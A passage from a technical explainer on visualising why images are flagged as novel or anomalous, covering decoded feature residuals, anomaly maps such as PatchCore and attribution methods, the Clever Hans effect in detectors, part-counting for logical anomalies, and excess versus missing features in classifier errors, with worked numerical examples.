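|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 80% | 19% |
| Network trained with pixel loss only | 46% | 79% |
| Network trained with all three losses | 55% | 48% |

Lee and Wagstaff chose the network with all three losses because its pictures had sharp edges, detailed textures and accurate shapes and colors. That is sensible if people are to read the pictures, but gradient descent matches the features much more closely. A picture from the chosen method, even for an ordinary photograph, has features about half as far from the intended ones as those of an unrelated image would be. (Gradient descent has a built-in advantage on this measure, since feature error is what it minimizes, and it can lower the error with patterns that mean nothing to people.)

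### Two repairs for residuals

The decoder was made for feature vectors of real photographs, but DEMUD-VIS needs pictures of a reconstruction and a residual, neither of which comes from a photograph. Lee and Wagstaff therefore made two changes.

The first concerns negative values. After layers fc6 and fc7, CaffeNet applies rectification, which replaces every negative value with zero. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their decoder on features taken after this step, so it had never processed negative values from these layers. A residual contains many negative values, because any feature weaker than the model predicted produces one. Lee and Wagstaff therefore took the features before rectification and trained a new decoder on them.

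Even then, the decoder sometimes returned the blank or unreadable pictures mentioned earlier. This happened with residuals from fc6 and fc8 but not with those from fc7. The values in a residual can fall in a very different range from those of a real photograph. For fc6, Lee and Wagstaff added the same constant to every feature so that the residual's mean matched that of the reconstruction:

r′ = r + (mean of x̂ − mean of r)

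(This follows their description. Their printed formula uses the symbol for the selected image instead of the reconstruction, which would give a different constant.)

In the earlier fruit example, the daisy had a reconstruction of (9, 5, 0) for yellow, round and dark center, and a residual of (0, 0, 4). The means are 4.67 and 1.33, so the constant is 3.33 and the decoder receives (3.33, 3.33, 7.33). The dark center still has the highest value, but yellow and round are no longer zero, even though the model had accounted for them completely. The rival image had a reconstruction of (8, 6, 0) and a residual of (−1, −1, 1), which becomes (4, 4, 6). This image was less yellow than expected, but the decoder receives a positive value for yellow.

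A real residual has thousands of features and the constant can be negative, so the effect on the picture is hard to predict. The shift also does not change the spread of the values. Lee and Wagstaff report that the shift produced meaningful pictures for fc6 but did not completely solve the problem for fc8.

### What the pictures can get wrong

There may be no photograph whose features equal a given residual. The decoder will output a picture anyway, and its training doesn't guarantee what that picture will look like. The reconstruction has a milder form of the same problem because it is a mixture of earlier images' features. When Dosovitskiy and Brox gradually mixed the fc6 features of two photographs, the decoded pictures morphed smoothly from one into the other. A strange hybrid of a lemon and a flower may be an accurate picture of a mixture or a decoding error, and a reader can't tell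 which from the picture alone.

A decoder can also add content that the features do not contain. In a 2015 test, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a network to predict color images from features computed on gray versions of them. The network often colored grass, sky and trees correctly because it had learned their usual colors, but it sometimes chose the wrong color. Decoding random feature vectors also produced somewhat realistic pictures. The 2016 decoder is trained to produce even more realistic pictures, and it turned one test image into dogs when decoding from fc7 and fc8. A recognizable object in a decoded residual is therefore weak evidence that the residual contained that object.

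Decoding may also lose the size of a difference. Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced all the positive values in an fc6 vector with one fixed number, and the decoded picture hardly changed. The novelty score, however, depends on the square of each residual value. If the DEMUD-VIS decoder behaves the same way, a difference that barely affected the score could look as prominent as the main one. Their result may not carry over, because they used features taken after rectification.

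The two pictures don't add up to the original image. The selected image's feature vector is the sum of the reconstruction and the residual, but decoding is not linear, so combining a picture of lemons with one of a pale flower with a dark middle doesn't produce a daisy. For fc6, even the vectors no longer add up once the residual has been shifted.

Pictures are bad at showing absence. Wagstaff and Lee's picture of the rover's dust-removal tool has a yellow-green tint in the ground behind the tool. They explain that the ground in this image is less red than in the one selected earlier, and that the lack of red appears as extra yellow and green. Without that explanation, a reader could reasonably think the model had detected something green on Mars. Displaying missing features separately would avoid this confusion.

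### A suggested check: encode the picture again

Lee and Wagstaff judged their pictures by looking at them and by asking volunteers to use them. A cheap additional check, suggested here and not part of their method, would be to run each picture back through CaffeNet and compare the result with the vector that the decoder received:

E = ‖Φ(D(v)) − v‖ / N

Here v is the vector to turn into a picture, D(v) is the picture decoded from it, Φ maps a picture to its features, and N is the average distance between the features of two unrelated images. This is the feature error from the table above, applied to reconstructions and residuals.

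The value for ordinary photographs would provide a baseline. Dosovitskiy and Brox reported 48% for fc6, but the baseline would have to be measured separately for Lee and Wagstaff's retrained decoder. If residuals scored about the same as photographs, their pictures would be about as trustworthy. If they scored near 100%, the pictures would reveal little about the residuals, however convincing they looked.

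Two additional tests would make the result easier to interpret. The first checks whether each picture's features are closer to its own residual than to the residuals of other selections, after subtracting each vector's mean so that the added constant doesn't make them all look alike. The second uses gradient descent to find the image whose features come closest to the residual. If even that image's features are far from the residual, the problem is the residual, and a better decoder won't fix it.

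The check misses errors in image properties that CaffeNet doesn't respond to, because a decoder can fill those in arbitrarily without raising E. A low E also doesn't guarantee that people will interpret the picture correctly.

### Reading three explanations

Using fc6, DEMUD-VIS selected the school bus third from the yellow images, after a lemon and a daisy. The reconstruction comes close to the color of the bus but lacks its parts. The residual shows the windows, the wheels and a stop sign in washed-out colors, because the yellow was already in the reconstruction. The explanation is clear, but almost any bus would have novel wheels and windows compared with a lemon and a daisy, so the picture gives no reason to think that this bus is unusual.

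The dust-covered sensor on the Mars rover is a subtler case. DEMUD-VIS selected a clean view of the sensor second and the dusty view fifteenth. The reconstruction of the dusty view shows the sensor in its clean state, and the residual shows a darker, dirtier surface. Wagstaff and Lee had described the dusty sensor in 2018 as distinctly redder than expected, which fits dust. The scientists attributed the difference to dust, but the model had no information about dates or dust. It detected only a difference in appearance, and a change in lighting or in the camera could in principle produce a similar one.

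In the third example, Lee and Wagstaff ran DEMUD-VIS on 63 ImageNet images labeled "tiger cub". The ninth image selected was a mislabeled leopard cub. Its reconstruction contains something like tiger stripes, because the model was based only on tiger cubs, and the residual shows the leopard's spots and a green leaf. The stripes are probably the most useful part of the explanation, because they show the expected pattern where the leopard has spots. The leaf is also new but unrelated to the labeling error, and the picture doesn't show how much the leaf and the spots each contributed to the novelty score. Eight correctly labeled cubs ranked above the leopard, so someone looking for labeling errors would still have to look through the list and recognize a leopard.

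### Newer features and decoders

Researchers now have much better tools for both halves of this process. Lee and Wagstaff cited a 2017 finding that networks trained with labels give better features than networks trained without them. That finding predates DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, two Meta networks that learn from unlabeled images and are now common sources of general-purpose features.

These features can also produce good pictures. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) keeps DINOv2 fixed and trains only a decoder for its features. Measured by rFID, the decoded pictures are as good as or better than those from SD-VAE, a standard image compressor trained specifically to reconstruct images. rFID compares the overall statistics of a set of decoded pictures with those of the originals, so a decoder can score well by filling in plausible detail. A novelty explanation,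 however, needs the actual detail of one particular image.

*DINO-Tok* (2025) also measured how closely each picture matched its original, with less encouraging results. With only the high-level DINO features, the match was 19.44 decibels (higher is better), and more than doubling the decoder's size raised it to just 19.56. Combining features from several layers raised it to 25.07 with the smaller decoder. This suggests that the high-level features lacked the detail, much as with fc8, so no decoder could have recovered it. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) also improved reconstruction by combining the network's last several layers.

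Using these features in DEMUD would again make its results depend on where objects appear in the image. The decoders mostly work from a grid of feature vectors, one for each small patch of the image. A 16-by-16 grid with 768 numbers per patch has 196,608 numbers, more than the pixel list at the start of this section. Because each patch has a fixed place in the feature list, an object that moves across the image changes many of the numbers, and DEMUD might treat it as new. Averaging over the grid removes most of the dependence on position, but it also discards the separate patch vectors that the decoder needs.

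Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, measured how averaging features affects the pictures recovered from them. They decode features with a diffusion model, which forms a picture by removing noise step by step, and then check whether a classifier treats the new picture like the original. With the full grid of features from three classifiers, the original's top class was among the five most likely classes for the new picture in 87% to 95% of cases. With averaged features, this fell to between 42% and 47%. As in the choice between fc6 and fc8, the features most convenient for comparing whole images are hard to turn back into pictures.

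A version of DINOv2 with four "registers", extra vectors that belong to no particular patch, may offer a compromise. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) trained a decoder to produce whole pictures from these four vectors alone, which would give DEMUD a much shorter list to model. The examples in the main paper were chosen after inspecting the outputs, so they may be better than average.

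Diffusion decoders can help reveal invented content because they can draw many pictures from the same features by starting from different random noise. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) introduced one such decoder, and *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) explains that whatever stays the same across the pictures comes from the features, while whatever varies does not. If the leopard's spots appeared in all of ten decoded residuals and the leaf in only two, a reader would have good reason to ignore the leaf. The test can fail, because a decoder with a strong bias, such as toward making grass green, could add the same thing every time.

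Decoding features into images doesn't always require diffusion. *The Domain Is a Residue* (2026) altered the features of simulated street scenes so that they decoded into realistic ones, and found that simpler decoders also worked. Decoders that reconstructed images more accurately preserved more of the scene.

Some of the new decoders already work on features that no photograph produced, as DEMUD-VIS does. *VFMF* (2025) compressed features before decoding them. Linear compression with principal components, closely related to DEMUD's SVD, lost information and gave blurry pictures, while a learned nonlinear compressor did much better. *Readout Representation* (2025) inverted features after deliberately disturbing them. Its pictures from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, were often a single flat color, similar to the blank residuals.

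Neukirch and colleagues come closest to turning a residual into a picture. They divide a feature vector into parts that stand for different concepts and shrink one part to a quarter of its size. They then decode the original and changed vectors with the same random noise. The difference between the two pictures shows where that concept appears in the image. One could shrink the residual in the same way, without having to decode it by itself.

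There seems to be no published example of these newer decoders being used on novelty residuals, though lesser-known work may exist. Better decoders alone may not be enough. Neukirch and colleagues got better results from shrinking features than from enlarging them, possibly because the enlarged features exceeded anything in the training data. They also say their method still needs a way to detect inputs outside its range, and a raw residual could well be such an input.

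## Mapping where in the image the surprise lies

An anomaly map scores how unexpected each pixel or region of an image is, and normally appears as a colored overlay. It is simpler than the decoded residual of the leopard cub, which shows spots and a leaf, but a factory inspector usually needs only simple information, such as which part of a bolt to look at. Most research on these maps comes from industrial inspection, and much of it uses MVTec AD, a public dataset of 15 types of product, from bottles to zippers, in which annotators have outlined the defects.

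### Pixel-wise reconstruction error

The simplest map keeps the squared error of each pixel separate instead of adding the errors up:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the image and x̂ᵢ is its brightness in the reconstruction, which usually comes from an autoencoder.

A row of six pixels crosses the edge of a metal part, with brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A small dent has darkened the fifth pixel from 0.9 to 0.7.

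| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Map | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

The autoencoder has removed the dent, as it should, but it has also blurred the edge of the part. The two edge pixels account for 82% of the total error, even though every good part has the same edge. Sharp outlines and fine textures tend to stand out in these maps because autoencoders blur them.

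If the autoencoder had instead rebuilt most of the dent, returning 0.75 for the fifth pixel, the dent's value in the map would be 0.0025, too small to see.

Both problems can occur in one image. In their 2020 study of the Clever Hans effect, Kauffmann and colleagues show a photograph, taken from above, of a bottle with a large contamination in the middle. Their autoencoder reproduced the contamination more easily than some harmless detail near the rim, so the map marked the rim. In another test, a filter had turned the inside of a handwritten digit from white to black, and the map marked only the digit's outline. Since the map shows the squared error, the autoencoder must have rebuilt the black interior fairly accurately.

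Some newer detectors, such as *SwinAD* (2026), reconstruct a network's features at several stages instead of the pixels. This probably reduces the problem of blurred edges, because features change less than pixels when an edge softens slightly. The model may still reconstruct the defect, however.

### Distance to the nearest stored patch

Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced PatchCore, the standard detector that uses a memory of normal patches. Its map gives each patch p of a new image the distance from its feature vector fₚ to the most similar vector m in the memory:

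Aₚ = minₘ ‖fₚ − m‖

The features come from the middle layers of a network trained on ImageNet. Roth and colleagues avoided the last layers because those layers keep less local detail and are biased toward ImageNet's classes. They also average each patch's features with those of its neighbors, so that small shifts matter less. To draw the map, they put each patch's distance at the patch's position on the grid, enlarge the grid to the size of the image and blur it slightly.

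The novelty score is the largest distance in the image, so a single strange patch is enough to raise it. (Roth and colleagues then adjust the score according to how unusual the nearest stored patch is, a correction that doesn't appear in the map.)

Suppose each patch has only two features, shine and roughness, and the memory holds (4, 1) for bare metal and (1, 3) for rubber. A new image has three patches. The first, (4, 2), is 1 away from the metal, and the second, (1, 3), matches the rubber exactly. The third, (4, 5), is 4 away from the metal and √13, or about 3.6, away from the rubber. The map's values are therefore 1, 0 and 3.6, and the score is 3.6.

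Current detectors still use this formula with small changes. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) averages the distances to the nine nearest stored patches, so a single odd patch in the memory has less influence. Other detectors use newer features, such as the one in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), which takes its patch vectors from the smallest version of DINOv3.

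These maps are coarser than they look. The nine-neighbor detector has 784 patches for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each patch corresponds to a square 8 pixels wide. The smooth outlines in the finished map come from enlarging and blurring the grid.

Patch distance also misses familiar parts that appear in the wrong number. If the new image had ten rubber patches instead of one, each would still get a value of 0. It can also miss parts in the wrong place, like the swapped numbers on the clock face, because PatchCore ignores position when it searches the memory. PaDiM, an earlier detector, learns what is normal separately for each position in the image. In principle this helps with misplaced parts, but Roth and colleagues point out that it makes the detector rely more on the images being aligned.

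### Dividing the novelty score among the pixels

Attribution calculates how much each pixel contributed to an image's novelty score. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, developed a way to do this for one-class support vector machines, which learn from normal examples only and keep some of them for comparison. They rewrote the score as a soft minimum of the distances to the kept examples, which depends mostly on the nearest example, with some influence from others nearly as close.

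Their attribution works backward from the score. It first divides the score among the stored examples, giving most of it to the nearest. It then divides each example's share among the pixels, in proportion to how much each pixel differs from that example. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, use a simple form of this for a related detector:

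Aᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ s (xᵢ − uⱼᵢ)² / ‖x − uⱼ‖²

Here s is the novelty score, uⱼ is reference image j, and wⱼ is its weight in the soft minimum. The weights add up to 1, so the values in the map add up to s.

Suppose an image has three pixels, (5, 2, 1), and the two reference images are (1, 2, 3) and (2, 6, 1). The squared distances are 20 and 25. Suppose also that the soft minimum gives the nearer reference image a weight of ¾ and the other ¼. The nearer image's share of the score is divided among the pixels in the ratio 16 : 0 : 4, and the other's in the ratio 9 : 16 : 0. The first pixel therefore gets 69% of the score, the second 16% and the third 15%. The second pixel gets a share even though it matches the nearer reference image exactly, because it differs a lot from the other one.

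Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon explain that a more obvious approach, using the gradient, can fail badly for novelty scores. The gradient measures how fast the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. For an image halfway between two reference images, the two references' contributions to the gradient cancel out. The gradient is then zero even for the pixels in which the image differs from both, however high the score is.

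They tested their own method on pairs of panels. In the normal images, the left panel showed one particular handwritten digit, such as a zero, and the right panel was blank. When they added a digit on the right, the attribution fell mostly on the right panel. When they also replaced the left digit with a different one, the attribution fell on both panels, while a simple Gaussian model used for comparison assigned little to the left panel.

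*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* took another route and built a network whose output is already a map. Each output value φ depends on a limited window of the image. The map and the novelty score are

A = √(φ² + 1) − 1, and s = the sum of all values in A

Training makes the score, which is the sum of the map's values, small for normal images and large for anomalous ones. The anomalous images can be unrelated photographs or normal images with artificial colored blobs added. If a tiny map had the outputs 0, 0, 0.5 and 3, its values would be 0, 0, 0.12 and 2.16, so the last window would account for 95% of the score. No separate method is needed to calculate these shares. The windows need to be fairly small, because larger ones gave blurrier maps that matched the annotated defects less well.

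Recent detectors use several kinds of attribution. *Semantic-Deviation-Anchored Multi-Branch Fusion for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2026) inspects images of coal on conveyor belts. It averages all the patch vectors in an image, measures how far this average is from normal, and calculates how leaving out each patch would change that distance. It combines these changes with nearest-patch distances. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) computes gradients for three different anomaly scores and merges them into one map.

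A map that adds up to the score can still assign parts of it to the wrong places. Shapley values, a popular form of attribution, average how much the score changes when an input is added to every possible combination of the others. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, applied them to two sensors with related readings, only one of which was faulty. In some cases, the probability that the test identified the working sensor as faulty approached 1 as the fault grew. Neighboring pixels are also strongly related, so the same error could occur in images, although Blum and colleagues did not test that. *ShapBPT* (2026) applies a Shapley-type method to reconstruction errors on images of hazelnuts, which adds another problem because those errors include noise as well as defects.

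### Changes that have no location

A map of locations can't express changes that affect the whole image. Suppose every pixel in a row of four becomes brighter by 0.1. The squared error is 0.01 at each pixel, and attribution gives each one a quarter of the score. If noise instead changes the pixels by +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1, the map is the same, even though the first image needs a different exposure and the second may come from a failing camera.

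Display software can make this worse by rescaling each map so that its highest value appears in full red. Both images then turn red all over, and so does an image that is only slightly brighter than normal.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues deal with this by dividing the score among frequencies as well as pixels. They use the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from broad to fine. In the example, uniform brightening falls entirely into the broadest pattern, while about 85% of the noise falls into the finest one. A reader can therefore tell the two changes apart by their frequencies, though not from the pixel map.

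### Counting parts

A bag of screws can have too few nuts even though each nut in it looks normal. Researchers call a missing nut a logical anomaly and a scratch or stain a structural one. On MVTec LOCO, a dataset with both types, PatchCore has an AUROC of 79.7% for logical anomalies and 87.7% for structural ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is chance.

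In *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (September 2026) presented a detector that adds object counts to patch maps without training a network. A person first names a few parts, such as "screw", "nut" and "washer". SAM3, an existing network that outlines objects that match a given phrase, then finds the parts in the image and gives a confidence for each. The detector counts them at five confidence thresholds, because the result can depend a lot on which single threshold is used.

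It compares each count cⱼ with the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of the same count in normal images. The contribution of a count to the novelty score is

wⱼ |cⱼ − μⱼ| / σⱼ, where wⱼ = 1 / (1 + (vⱼ / 0.25)²) and vⱼ = σⱼ / (μⱼ + 0.3)

The weight wⱼ is lower for counts that vary a lot in normal images. The detector uses a minimum σⱼ of 0.3 to avoid dividing by zero when a count never varies.

Suppose a package always has 2 labels and usually has about 40 granola flakes, with a standard deviation of 12. One package arrives with no labels and 25 flakes. The labels have a weight of 0.79 and contribute 5.2, while the flakes have a weight of 0.41 and contribute 0.5. The detector reports the observed and normal counts of the part with the largest contribution, so here it outputs "label: 0 vs. 2". A map could not have given this information, because a missing label has no pixels to highlight.

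Before reporting a count, the detector classifies the anomaly as logical or structural. It uses the counting score, two scores for the overall mix of content in the image, and two for patch distance. It divides each score by the value that 99% of normal images stay below, so anything above 1 is suspicious. Excess in the counting and mix scores is evidence of a logical anomaly, and excess in the patch scores is evidence of a structural one. If the structural excess is larger, the detector shows a patch map instead of a count.

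It identified the correct type for 73.8% of anomalies, averaged over the five products in the dataset. Accuracy was about 75% or better for four products but only 52.9% for pushpins, slightly better than a coin flip.

Agreement with the true type measures whether an explanation is correct, not whether it is faithful to the detector's decisions, though Li and colleagues take it as a sign that the explanations are largely faithful.

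A correct type also doesn't mean that the count is correct, so the 73.8% doesn't measure counting accuracy. SAM3 found different numbers of nuts in two normal bags of screws with identical contents, but the detector still got the type right for 81.3% of the anomalies in that product.

Counting seems to help detection. Without it, the AUROC for logical anomalies fell from 89.0% to 85.6%. But counting can't detect when the right parts are in the wrong places, and the mix scores also ignore exact position. Including these scores makes detection worse when the defects are purely structural. On MVTec AD, the detector reached 99.1% with only the two patch scores and 78.4% with all five, so the user has to know roughly what sort of defect to expect.

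A request to a model can also describe what is normal. *Deciding Without Pointing* (Hsiang-Hung Lee, 2026) tested Clef-flash, a model that answers a question about an image with a probability. Adding one sentence about the normal contents to the request raised the model's AUROC for logical anomalies from 46.6% to 70.5%. However, with that sentence included, the model flagged good products almost as often as defective ones at its default threshold.

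### Right verdicts from the wrong pixels

In their 2020 study, Kauffmann and colleagues measured the Clever Hans effect for three detectors: kernel density estimation, an autoencoder and a deep one-class model, which scores how far an image's features lie from those of normal images. They used MVTec AD and a set of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of alteration, because in both cases they knew which pixels were anomalous. They made an attribution map for each detector and calculated

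Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is measured by AUROC. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the map and the annotated defect, which is 100% if the two are identical up to a scale factor and 0% if they don't overlap. For each detector, the table shows the MVTec product with the largest gap between the two accuracies. The explanation accuracies were calculated by subtracting this gap from the detection accuracy.

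| Detector | Product | Detection accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class model | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |

The deep one-class model also had a gap of 74.9 on zippers. In the example shown, it responded mainly to the border between the zipper's fabric and the white background, but the defect was an opening in the middle.

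The gaps somewhat overstate the problem. A map that evenly marks a quarter of the defect and nothing else has a cosine similarity of only 50%, so a perfect detector with this map would still get a Clever Hans score of 50. The toothbrush result is harder to explain this way, because an even map inside the defect would have to cover just 4% of it to have a cosine similarity of 20.4%. The example images, such as the zipper, also show that some of the maps were in the wrong place.

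Each detector fails for a different reason. Photographs have so many pixels that the distances between them all become similar, so kernel density estimation ends up comparing each image with the average one. Wood grain always differs from that average. The deep model's features discard some properties of the image, possibly including the anomalous one. Averaging the scores of all three detectors reduced the Clever Hans effect, although the deep model alone had the highest detection accuracy.

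Relying on the wrong pixels can matter a great deal once a detector is in use. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues studied a detector that compares an image's pixels with those of its nearest reference images. They looked at five MVTec products on which it worked well. Its maps mostly highlighted the defects, with a smaller contribution from the background. The frequency analysis showed that this contribution came mainly from very fine detail.

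They then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, one that smooths out such detail. The detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, while PatchCore's fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the images before detection raised the scores to 0.93 and 0.96. Someone who had checked only the original maps would probably have approved the detector, since most of the marked pixels were in the right place.

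A map can also be wrong when the verdict is based on the right pixels. On MVTec AD, Clef-flash detected defective images with an AUROC of 92.4%. Lee also made a map from its attention weights, which determine how much the decision-making part of the network draws on each region of the image. The map's pixel-level AUROC, computed within each defective image and then averaged, was 39.1%, so it usually ranked the defect below the rest of the image.

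Blocking all attention from the decision part to the image did not change detection, because the information reached the decision part by another path. But when Lee replaced blocks of the image with the matching blocks from a normal image, the results showed that the decision did depend on the region with the defect. The attention map was clearly below chance for 8 of the 15 products, and the dependence on the defect was clear for only 6. Even so, the attention map alone would have wrongly suggested that Clef-flash's decisions did not depend on the defects.

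## Comparing an image with what its class usually shows: excess and missing features

Excess features are stronger than the model predicts from the reference set, and missing features are weaker. A map of surprising regions does not distinguish between them. The signs of DEMUD's residuals do, but a picture decoded from a residual mixes the two, which is how a lack of red on Mars appeared as a green tint.

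*Explaining Failure* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2020) separates excess features from missing ones to explain why a classifier gets some images wrong. Saliency maps often can't explain an error, because they may highlight the right object. VGG16, a network from 2014, labelled one photograph of goldfish "roundworm", even though the maps from existing methods concentrated on the fish. Hartley and colleagues use the training images of the photograph's true class as the reference set, to find what is unusual about these goldfish compared with other goldfish.

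### Scoring each filter against its class

The method uses the filters in the network's last convolutional layer. VGG16 has 512 of them and ResNet50, a network from 2015, has 2,048. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers for how strongly it responds at each position. The importance of filter n is

αₙ = the mean over all positions of (∂S/∂Aₙ) × Aₙ

Aₙ is the activation at a position, S is the network's score for the class, and ∂S/∂Aₙ is the gradient of that score with respect to the activation. Suppose a map has four positions with activations 0, 2, 6 and 1 and gradients 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The products are 0, 1, 3 and 0, and the filter's importance is their average, 1. The last position contributes nothing because the class score doesn't depend on it.

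To check this measure, Hartley and colleagues switched off VGG16's filters in order of importance. The network's accuracy fell faster than with any of the six other rankings they tried, including a random one.

They then calculate the importance of every filter for all the training images and store one distribution per class and filter. With 1,000 classes, VGG16 needs 512,000 distributions. A filter counts as "surprise" (an excess feature) if its importance in a new image is above the 99.9th percentile for the true class, and as "expectation" (a missing feature) if it is below the 0.1th percentile. For display, they drop any "expectation" filter whose average importance for the class is below the average of all filters, because low importance is not informative for a filter that hardly matters to the class anyway. They rank the remaining filters by αₙ − μₙ, where μₙ is the filter's mean importance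 for the class.

Some filters will pass these thresholds by chance. An ordinary image of the class has on average 512 × 0.001, or about 0.5, filters in each tail with VGG16, and about 2 with ResNet50. If the filters were independent, 40% of ordinary images would have at least one "surprise" filter in VGG16, and 87% would in ResNet50. The true shares are probably lower because filters tend to respond together, but a single surprise filter in ResNet50 is still no sign that anything is wrong. Hartley and colleagues don't compare the number of such filters in correctly classified and misclassified images, which would have shown how informative the thresholds are.

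The thresholds are also sensitive to outliers, because ImageNet has only about 1,200 training images per class and the 99.9th percentile depends on the one or two most extreme. Unlike the percentiles, the ranking by αₙ − μₙ doesn't account for how much a filter normally varies. Plain reconstruction error has the same weakness.

### Showing what is there and what isn't

To display an excess feature, Hartley and colleagues divide the image into about 50 superpixels, which are small regions of similar color. They trace gradients from the surprising filter back to the pixels, ignoring all other filters in the layer, and outline the region with the highest score. Next to it they show the training images that activate the same filter most strongly.

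In the goldfish photograph, the outlined region was the fish at the bottom, and the training images showed wheels. They suggest this "wheel" filter presumably caused the error. VGG16 classified the photograph correctly once they blanked out that fish.

However, the explanation is incomplete, because nothing obvious links wheels to roundworms. Also, if αₙ uses the gradient of the goldfish score, as the comparison with goldfish statistics implies, an unusually high value means that the filter added more to the goldfish score than usual, or took less away. It could then have caused the error only by helping the roundworm score even more, which αₙ doesn't measure. Calculating the filter's importance for "roundworm" would have shown whether it did. Blanking the fish doesn't show this, because the fish activates many other filters too.

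A missing feature has no region in the image to outline, so the method shows only training images of the true class that strongly activate the filter. In one example, the network misclassified a photograph of a gila monster, a kind of lizard, on a red surface. The highlighted areas in the training images were pale ground and white objects around the lizards rather than the lizards themselves. When Hartley and colleagues made the red pixels in the photograph white with a photo editor, the network classified it correctly. They concluded that the network had learned to associate gila monsters with certain surfaces.

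This is a good use of a missing feature because it led to a specific prediction they could test. But they tested it on one image and don't report whether the filter's importance rose or whether another color would have worked as well. Perhaps the red did the harm and the white was not needed.

Other examples are less surprising. One picture showed a partridge among bare branches, without the foliage found in other partridge pictures. In another, the violin was too small to activate a filter that responds to the bow.

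### Do most errors come from missing features?

Hartley and colleagues also average the deviations over all N filters:

β = (1/N) × the sum of (αₙ − μₙ)

β was negative for 86.60% of the images that VGG16 misclassified and for 45.88% of those it got right. For ResNet50 the figures were 90.20% and 47.67%. They take this as a sign that most errors happen because the image lacks features the network expects, not because something surprising overpowers the rest.

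Within each class, β also ranked images almost exactly as the class score did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.998 for VGG16 and 0.999 for ResNet50. These correlations follow largely from the formula, so they are not strong support for the method.

The reason is easiest to see in a simplified ResNet50. Suppose the network averages each activation map to a single number aₙ and then computes the class score as

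S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

where each w is a fixed weight and b is a constant. If each map has K positions, the gradient at every position is wₙ/K, so αₙ = wₙaₙ/K. Adding up all the importances gives (S − b)/K, and therefore

β = (S − S̄) / (K × N)

where S̄ is the average score of the class's training images. β is then just the class score with a constant subtracted and a different scale, and the correlation has to be 1.

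For example, suppose there are three filters, with K = 1 and b = 0.5. The filters contribute 6, 2 and −1 to an image's score, which is therefore 7.5. Their class averages are 4, 3 and −1, which give an average score of 6.5. The deviations are 2, −1 and 0, so β is ⅓, which equals (7.5 − 6.5)/3.

The real networks are less simple. ResNet50 adds the output of an earlier block before averaging, and VGG16 has three more layers between the activation maps and the score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove a more general result for networks that use rectification:

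score = the sum of (gradient × input) + the sum of (gradient × bias)

Biases are the constants a network adds at each layer. Without them, doubling the input doubles the score, and the products of gradient and input add up exactly to the score. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) uses this identity to split VGG16's score of 23.7 for a picture of a gazelle. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checks it numerically and finds only rounding errors.

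If VGG16's last activation maps are treated as the input to the layers after them, the first sum is K times the sum of all the importances. Only the bias term can make β rank images differently from the score. A correlation of 0.998 shows that this term doesn't change the order much, and very little else. (At one point Hartley and colleagues describe taking gradients from the class's softmax probability instead of its score. Those gradients shrink toward zero when the network is very confident, so the near-perfect correlation suggests that they used the score.)

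The result for misclassified images is therefore also unsurprising, since it means roughly that when a network picks the wrong class, the true class usually has a low score. An error also depends on the winning class's score, which β leaves out. Suppose a typical goldfish picture scores 20 for "goldfish" and 8 for "roundworm", and a misclassified one scores 13 and 14. The goldfish score is 7 lower and the roundworm score is 6 higher, so both contributed about equally to the error, but β records only the lower goldfish score. This omission is probably why the correlation dropped to 0.782 and 0.801 when Hartley and colleagues used the softmax probability, which depends on the scores of all the classes.

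A low β doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because some filters have negative weights for a class. If a filter for another breed's snout has a weight of −2 for "Irish setter", and its activation rises from the usual 1 to 4, its contribution falls from −2 to −8. β then goes down even though the image has an excess of that feature.

VGG16 misclassified about 28% of the images overall. This implies that it misclassified roughly 43% of images with a negative β (those below their class average), compared with 9% of images with a positive β.

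A typical image would have a β near zero, although Hartley and colleagues describe images with a large β as strongly typical of the training set. A very strange image can also have a β near zero, because large positive and negative deviations can cancel out. β therefore measures how much evidence the network detected for the class, and would make a poor novelty score.

At the extremes, though, errors with a high β mostly involved similar or related classes, such as a pop bottle labelled "beer bottle" or an academic gown labelled "mortarboard". Errors with a low β often involved a small object or an object in an unusual medium.

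### Correcting images by blanking regions

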